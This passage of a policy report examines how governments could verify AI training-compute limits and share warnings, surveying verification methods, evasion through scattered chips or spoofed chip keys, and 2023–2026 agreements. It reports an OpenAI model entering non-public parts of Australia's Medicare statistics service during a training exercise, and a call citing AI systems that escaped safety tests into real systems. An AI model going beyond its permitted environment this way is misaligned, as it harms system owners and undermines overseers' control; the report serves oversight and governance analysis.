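1. Before the year begins, they settle which computation counts. They also agree on a short program that adds up the operations in a run and prints "yes" if the total is above 10^26 and "no" otherwise.
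2. Each evening the developer sends Beijing the fingerprint of that day's log. It does so on every day of the year, including days without training, so that Beijing can't work out when the run began or ended.
3. A checker whom both sides accept compares a sample of the logs with the chip register, electricity readings and repeated jobs.
4. At the end of the year, the program confirms that the logs match the fingerprints, adds up the run's daily totals and prints "yes".

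Beijing learns very little from this. If its analysts assume that each chip did at most 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they can calculate that the run took at least about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. But a run ten times as large would have produced the same answer. They can't estimate the number of chips without the run's dates, and they learn nothing about the model's data, algorithms or performance.

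The two governments would have to limit the number of questions. If Beijing knew that a run's total lay between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP and could ask about a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow it to within 1 per cent. They should therefore fix the threshold in advance and allow one answer for each run.

Someone also has to run the program without revealing the logs to the Chinese government. The two governments could appoint an inspector they both trust, who would read everything and report only a one-word finding. This is possible today, but a spy who recruited the inspector would get the logs.

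Confidential computing avoids the need for such a person. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, both sides review the code, each supplies its private data, and the chip reveals only the final result. Recent AI chips include this feature, but the board warns that its protections probably can't withstand every attack by a state.

A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer could prove that its daily totals add up to more than 10^26 without disclosing any of them. Existing software can easily do this for a few hundred numbers. Using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the chips performed each operation would take far more computing power than the training itself.

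The answer would also come late, because the hypothetical run doesn't pass 10^26 until day 84 and an accurate record could not show a "yes" before then. If Beijing wanted time to prepare, the developer would have to state its plans before day 0, and it could still change them. The yes-or-no method is therefore better for checking compliance with a limit than for giving early warning.

But if there were a limit, Beijing would mainly need to trust the answer "no", and it could do so only if it also had evidence about chips outside the logs. Getting that evidence would require most of the intrusive checks that the method was meant to avoid.

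### What is usable today

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development. The methods that are already usable mostly depend on people having access, and researchers aim to replace that access with hardware that both sides can trust.

| Method | What it could establish about the invented run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
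| Developer and cloud-company records | Size, dates and customer, if the records are honest | Usable now, given a legal duty to disclose them |
| Chip counts, cameras and electricity meters | Whether the site could have carried out the run | Usable now, with access to the site |
| Satellites and other intelligence | That a large data centre exists | Usable now for large sites; weak for small ones |
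| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of false records or hidden sites | Usable now, if governments protect them |
| Commitments to daily logs | That nobody changed the logs later | The mathematics is ready; governments must agree on the contents |
| Confidential computing | The answer to an agreed question about private data | Available on recent chips, but not safe against every state |
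| Repeating recorded jobs | That the chips did what the logs claim | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring on chips | Where the chips are and what kind of work they do | Research |

Monitoring chips remotely is difficult. Servers in known places could work out roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a chip were 8,000 kilometres further from a server than its owner claimed, the round trip would take at least 80 milliseconds longer. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can reply from somewhere else.

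Belfield describes another test, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but it could equally be serving customers. The test reveals nothing about the content of the work, which protects the developer but means the auditor can't tell which explanation is correct.

Another approach limits what the chips can do instead of monitoring them. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could run models for users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment. It would suit a treaty that banned large training runs, but not a reporting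 system that permitted them.

Estimates of when the most secure devices could be ready vary widely. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that it would take another two to five years to develop a way to monitor chips remotely with confidence, and they knew of no significant recent progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that some experts thought hardware useful between rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others thought it impossible. A government negotiating an agreement now should therefore plan to rely on inspectors and records.

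### Runs spread across many small sites

A developer could try to avoid these checks by scattering its chips. The draft MIRI treaty requires countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. One reason for this limit is that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about 240 years to complete the invented training run. But a developer could connect many clusters of this size over the internet, and if officials found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

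MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) admits that the original treaty did not deal adequately with distributed training. Its author reviewed experiments on the method and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work at a larger scale. MIRI then added a second limit, which would also require countries to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

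The change matters most for older chips. The 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 has as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of the computing power. Under the original rule, an evader could have kept about 50 A100s at each site. Under the new one, it could keep only 16, which together have much less memory for a large model. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

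A state that badly wanted such a model might pay double. The number of sites is probably the better deterrent, because MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands, each with technicians who could reveal the project. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that goes beyond any published experiment. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more cautious about somewhat larger sites, warning that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

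If an agreement only required reports, a developer would gain little by scattering its chips to avoid sending a date and a number. It would have more reason to do so if the report could lead to a ban, sanctions or the loss of its chips, so an agreement with stronger penalties also needs stronger checks.

### Why states would join

Belfield argues that a government with a strong AI industry would gain access to chips from such an arrangement. He says the threat to cut off supplies would remain effective because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next, so countries can't rely on stockpiles for long.

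This threat would work on countries that import most of their chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It would work much less well on the two countries that matter most, the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China, which is already under export controls and is building its own supply chain. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way to have the restrictions loosened, which the present controls don't. But he also expects China to be left out of the agency that would certify it.

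The UN Scientific Advisory Board's model puts pressure on developers instead, since a company can't rent chips without giving notification. The board recognises that developers could avoid controls by renting in another jurisdiction. Every important provider would therefore have to take part, and a country that stayed out could attract customers by not requiring notification.

Scher and colleagues would also deny chips to countries outside the treaty. They rely even more on fear, arguing that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade any government. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their case therefore depends on leaders changing their minds about the danger. Verification technology cannot bring about that change, but good verification could make an agreement easier once it had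 happened.

### Military and other secret facilities

Governments will want the national security exceptions that Trager accepted, but broad ones would make reports hard to check. If military bases were exempt and the invented developer ran its 28,000 chips on one, the country's largest training run could go unreported.

Scher and colleagues would keep sensitive sites inside the system but use more automated monitoring there and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. They admit that other countries may think this unfair. This approach would also be difficult to adopt soon, because secret sites would depend most on automated monitoring that is still being developed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for highly sensitive computing. That could help with jobs both sides agreed to run there, but a government would be very unlikely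 to move its intelligence work to a building it shared with a rival.

A narrower exception, which might be easier to accept, would allow a military data centre to keep its work secret if it let outsiders measure its electricity supply at the fence. A site drawing 5 megawatts could power about 3,600 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would need more than two years to match the hypothetical training run. Foreign officials could leave such a site alone, and the two governments would have to negotiate closer checks only for the few secret sites large enough to matter.

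## What governments have done since 2023

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Since then, allied governments have tested models together and compared results. In the autumn of 2026, a larger group, including the United States and China, began promising to warn each other about serious incidents. Governments have shown much less interest in notifying each other about training, and none of the main agreements they have published since Bletchley calls for it.

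### Joint testing by allies

Britain set up its testing institute around the time of the summit, and the United States soon followed. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would work together. Later that year the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release.

For each test, the developer gave both institutes access to the unreleased model. The institutes ran their own evaluations, such as whether the model could help someone attack a computer network, then compared findings and published a joint report. British officials therefore received two of the five kinds of information: pre-release access from an American company and evaluation results from the American government.

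Testers also learn a little about training when a developer arranges a test like this. If a developer asks UK AISI to keep staff free for three weeks in May, British officials can guess that a new model will be finished by then. This gives them part of the information a training notification would, but not the size of the run, and the developer decides how early to ask.

The American institute, CAISI, has since widened its own access, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and the institute planned from the start to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The agreements provide information only to the US government. How much of it the British government receives depends on the agreements' terms and on what American officials choose to pass on.

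The two institutes have also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They could test it without the Chinese government's cooperation because Moonshot had released it to the public. Both governments therefore received evaluation results only after anyone could use the model.

### What the International Network shares

The International Network brings this work to more countries. Its ten members, which did not include China, held their first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

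For their first joint exercise, the Network's members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Because anyone could download the model, they could compare methods without asking a developer for special access or worrying about a leak. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists two later results of the Network's work: a joint test of AI agents in July 2025 and a February 2026 statement on which practices members agree on for automated evaluations. By then the Network had dropped "safety" from its name.

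Most of this belongs in the tier that Thurnherr thinks institutes should share by default. It is still useful, because results are hard to exchange until testers agree on methods. If a British institute finds that a model can complete 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and a Kenyan institute finds that it can complete only 20 per cent, the Kenyan testers may simply have given the model fewer attempts. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the same point about differing benchmarks and risk categories. They suggest that institutes first exchange methods and run joint tests, and only later consider accepting each other's results.

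The Network has published nothing to suggest that its members receive unreleased models or training plans through it. A member such as Kenya, which has no frontier developer and no separate arrangement with the US government, gains skills from the Network but probably doesn't get early warning.

### Who controls British access to American models

In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to some of Anthropic's models, showing that it could restrict what its allies received. A rule of that kind could also affect foreign government testers, unless officials exempted them.

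The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, and had later reversed this decision. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' account of that report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both claims therefore rest on one newspaper's reporting, and it isn't clear whether the companies complied with the request.

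If the report is right, the episode shows how much British testing depends on the American government. The developer of the invented run plans to release its model on day 130, 30 days after training ends. If it complied with the request, British testers would get the model on day 130, when everyone else did. American officials wouldn't need a law to bring this about, because Britain has no legal right to the model and a company that expects new federal rules has good reason to do what the administration asks.

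A developer would find it much harder to comply with a similar request from Washington in the European Union, where it has a legal duty to notify the Commission of the training run. To comply, it would have to break European law or keep its model off the European market. Washington could press the EU to change the law, as governments often do with trade rules, but it couldn't stop the notifications by privately asking a few companies.

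The administration may also want more of the industry's computing done in the United States. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He said this at a press briefing, and it may never become a rule. If it did, fewer countries would host American training runs. The Norwegian government, for example, couldn't use a data centre's power contract or building permit to learn about a run in Texas.

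### OpenAI's report to Australia

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI, a US company, told the Australian government that one of its models had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident happened in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI learned of it in August. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

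The report reached Canberra between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI discovered the intrusion, and at least 10 weeks after the intrusion itself. If Australian security staff had noticed the intruder in June, they would have had to work out for themselves whether a hostile state was responsible.

A strict reporting deadline would have helped only a little. Even if OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of discovery, the Australians would have heard in August at the earliest. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its model had done, and only closer monitoring during training could have shortened that part.

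OpenAI told the affected government directly instead of relying on the US government to pass the information on. California law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the incident even to the state's emergency office, because nobody was hurt. Direct contact was probably the quickest option, but it depends on the company being willing to share the information and knowing whom to call. A developer might be less willing, and less sure whom to call, if its model had entered a system in China or in a country where it had no office.

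Australian officials also learned from the report that in June OpenAI had been training or testing a model that could reach outside systems. They found this out only because the model had gone outside the environment it was meant to stay in.

### Reports under the G7 code of conduct

Groups of states have mostly dealt with reporting through voluntary codes and declarations. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it. Participating companies answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, protect their systems and test their models. The OECD publishes the answers, so governments inside and outside the G7 see the same information as the companies' competitors.

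The questions are about a company's general practices, so the developer of the invented run could explain at length how it tests models for dangerous abilities without mentioning that it was training one. The reports help officials compare companies, but they don't replace any of the five kinds of information about a particular model.

The OECD published a separate framework for AI incidents in the same month. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe it as a set of compatible items for incident reports that each country can adapt to its own rules. If Australia and Japan both used these items, each could read the other's reports without working out what the categories meant, but neither would be obliged to share them.

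### The call of 22 September 2026

Twelve days after OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion, the Dutch government published a call for tighter control of frontier AI. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The call mentions AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and entered real-world systems without permission.

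The signatories want AI companies to test models before release and to let qualified outside experts assess them. The signatories also want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluations and scientific advice.

The call also asks members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The thresholds would measure capability rather than the size of a training run. In the invented run, states might therefore meet over the finding on day 60 that a trial version can break into power-grid controls, if somebody reported it, but not over the plan to train on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

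According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the governments asking for incident reports were mainly ones that would receive them rather than supply them. That same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency.

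### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, some of the missing governments signed a different text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Nine governments signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Germany, Australia and the European Commission had supported the September call but did not sign the Paris declaration.

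The declaration's third part states that the signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The sentence that fills in the details is weaker. In it the signatories "recognize the value" of three things:

- agreeing on how to classify incidents;
- sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other "precursor signals" of serious harm;
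- exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what it might cover.

A government could share nothing and still say that it recognised the value of sharing. The text sets no deadline, names no office to receive reports and has no rule on passing them on.

The phrase "precursor signals" is still useful because it covers warnings that come before any harm. The day-60 finding about power grids seems to fit, even though nobody has attacked a grid and the model is still in training. The declaration also covers exchanges between companies and governments, so an American developer that had signed could tell the French government about the finding directly. But the US government hasn't signed, and after the dispute about British testing, a developer would probably check with Washington first.

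A training notification fits the wording less well, because a plan to start a large run on a certain date is not in itself a sign of coming harm. A government could argue that a run ten times larger than any before it was such a sign, but a developer that preferred to say nothing could easily disagree.

The commitment on evaluation results is firmer. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include stress test results. The signatory that ran a test would presumably decide what counts as sensitive, and it might withhold any finding about a serious weakness. The remaining findings would still help institutes that can't afford their own tests.

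The declaration mentions training only once, where developers promise to have ways of shutting down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. Such measures are meant for events like OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian service. But the developers don't promise to tell anyone that a model is in training, or that they have had to shut one down.

### New institutions in Geneva and Shanghai

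The United Nations and China have also been building institutions. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organization's purposes are to promote beneficial, safe and fair AI. The chair's statement from a conference held in China at the same time called for early warning of risks, emergency response and, where necessary, international crisis-management mechanisms.

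These aims are general, and the published accounts describe no channel for one government to send reports to another. The new organisation could matter later because it gives China a forum that the United States doesn't lead. Chinese officials objected to the American-backed statement on missile notices, so they might find a common reporting form easier to accept if it came from Shanghai.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

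Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That is probably why his government did not join the Paris Declaration. It has been more willing to deal bilaterally with China.

In September 2026, before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented an American proposal for a new notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to a wire story published by ABC News as *Bessent* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two leaders had agreed on the outline. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in Global Times, lists the AI agreement alongside results on other subjects, including tariffs, drug control and Iran.

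*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage, only a few lines long, from each government's statement. In both passages, the governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The passages differ slightly. The American one uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one puts it "in" November.

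They leave out nearly everything an official would need in order to use the channel. Suppose that a Chinese company's AI agent enters the network of an American hospital, and that a ministry in Beijing finds out on a Friday evening. The published statements don't tell the ministry:

- whether the intrusion counts as an incident if the agent did no damage;
- how soon it has to send a message;
- which American office would receive it;
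- whether American officials could pass the message on to the hospital, to the press or to Britain;
- what they would do next, for example whether they would wait for an explanation before retaliating.

The 1988 missile agreement answers most of these questions for missiles. The United States and China may have privately settled some of them for AI. Commentators quickly noticed the gaps. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line, according to AFP comments reported by The Straits Times. Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the idea with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. EconoTimes reports his argument that the United States and China still haven't agreed on when to give notice or how to respond,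 so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The United States could at least offer the definition of a "control incident" in the federal guidance from October. The intrusion into the hospital would meet that definition whether or not it caused damage. But the guidance is voluntary, and neither government has publicly linked it to the channel.

### Bessent's account and the meeting in Shenzhen

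Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech before the next summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments would have a direct line to warn each other when something went seriously wrong. He also expected them "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

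An exchange of testing practices would be real progress, because it would give Chinese and American officials some of what members of the International Network already share. They could compare methods without disclosing results. However, EconoTimes notes that the public Chinese summary of the September agreement didn't list these topics, so they may have been mainly American hopes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and that distrust could hold it back.

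Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Several statements over the following days described the results on AI, but these accounts don't match very well.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, announces that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations. Xinhua also quoted Xi as telling Trump that the countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

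Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Compliance would also be very hard to check, and the agreement doesn't require either side to share any information with the other.

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

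Neither VOA nor WGCU reports that Washington and Beijing held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, exchanged testing practices or opened the incident channel. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that the two governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue. On the public evidence to late November, none of the five kinds of information had passed between them under the September agreement. They had promised each other incident reports, and one of them expected an exchange on how to test models.

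Wider tensions between the United States and China did not help. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met, and that the Chinese foreign ministry gave neither details nor a timetable for the action plan. It quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic, who thinks Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". A more charitable explanation is that officials had only eight weeks between the two meetings, which is very little time to agree on definitions and procedures with a rival. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

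### How many countries exchange warnings

Individual cases give little idea of how common such exchanges are. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh surveyed 24 countries for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. Contributors to the survey include staff of Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

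The survey grades each country on 22 indicators, using the grades S (the highest), A, B, C and D. It doesn't give countries an overall score or rank them. The grades depend on yes-or-no facts that researchers looked up in public sources. In the findings, an S or an A counts as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

The indicator for cross-border notification rests on four facts:

1. The country's computer emergency team belongs to an international or regional network.
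2. The country has signed an arrangement with another country for sharing information about risks that explicitly covers AI.
3. It has issued a notice, warning or guidance on AI safety or security jointly with a foreign institution since 2024.
4. It has taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Facts 2, 3 and 4 |
| A | Fact 4, and either 2 or 3 |
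| B | Any one of 2, 3 and 4 |
| C | Fact 1 only |
| D | None of them |

Seven of the 24 countries earned an S or an A, compared with 14 on the indicator for taking part in international bodies, standards and joint tests. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that cooperation still consists mainly of membership and dialogue, while routine information sharing is at an early stage.

The figure of seven is a rough guide, because the grades give a lot of weight to exercises and so measure preparedness better than the number of warnings countries send. A government that had signed an agreement with its neighbours and sent them ten warnings a year, but had never joined an exercise, would get only a B. Another could earn an A by attending one exercise and co-signing one piece of guidance, without ever sending a warning. One argument for this weighting is that an exercise shows whether a message reaches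 the right people. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 nearly caused a disaster because nobody had made sure of that.

The survey could also miss secret arrangements. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and intelligence services that share warnings about AI are unlikely to disclose it. The cut-off date of 31 August 2026 excludes OpenAI's report to Australia, the September call, the US–China channel and the Paris Declaration. The 24 countries, which include China, the United States and India but not Kenya, are not a random sample, and the survey doesn't extend its findings to other countries.

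Only six of the 24 have relatively stable domestic arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This fits Lee and Hedlin's doubts about whether the United States and China have enough to exchange, and suggests that the problem extends beyond those two countries.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend common fields for incident reports, specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding. They also recommend joint exercises, citing one that the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to test how countries would share information in a disease outbreak. The published statements on the US–China channel lack most of these measures.

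### Training notifications in these texts

The survey divides its 22 indicators into 130 smaller ones, on subjects from training data to courses for civil servants. Its definition of frontier AI deliberately includes no threshold for training compute. This is reasonable because thresholds quickly become outdated, but it also means that no indicator specifically covers whether a country requires developers to report large training runs.

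The same is true of what governments have done and promised. The table marks the kind of information involved in each case.

| Case | From whom to whom | Kind of information | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK joint testing | Developers to both institutes, and the institutes to each other | Pre-release access; evaluation results | Carried out since 2024; the US reportedly asked developers to withhold unreleased models from Britain, then relented |
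| International Network | Members to each other and the public | Evaluation results and methods | Carried out since 2024 |
| CAISI's agreements | Five developers to the US government | Pre-release access | In place; sharing with allies depends on the terms |
| Medicare intrusion | OpenAI to the Australian government | Incident report | Sent on 10 September |
| OECD framework for the G7 code | Companies to the public | General practices; none of the five kinds for a particular model | In use, voluntary |
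| Call by 21 countries and the Commission | Governments to each other | Incident reports | Proposed |
| Paris Declaration | Governments and companies to each other and the public | Incident reports and precursor signals; non-sensitive evaluation results | Promised, without a procedure |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments to each other | Incident reports | Agreed, without a public definition |
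| US–China dialogue | The two governments to each other | Testing methods | Expected by Bessent; no exchange reported |

The table includes no security details, as expected from the frameworks for sorting information. It also includes no training notifications, but sensitivity explains this less well, because a date and a rounded amount of compute reveal less than access to an unreleased model, which British testers have had.

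Two other explanations seem more likely. Most governments have no notifications of training runs to share, because no law requires companies to send them any. Also, leaders in 2026 had just read about AI agents breaking into government websites. They wanted to hear about the next break-in, and a notice that a company was about to start a training run wouldn't have told them about it.

The European Commission is the exception, because it receives notifications by law and is allowed to share them with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. It signed the September call, which asks governments to share incident reports. None of the texts in the table provides the confidentiality arrangement it would need to share notifications. The Commission also isn't a party to the Paris Declaration, whose signatories might one day explore such an arrangement.

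In the invented run, governments would therefore get very different amounts of warning. The Commission would receive its notice 46 days before training began. British testers might hear of the model some weeks before day 100, if the developer wanted them to test it and the US government didn't object. Officials in Nairobi and Beijing would probably learn about it from the company's announcement on day 130.
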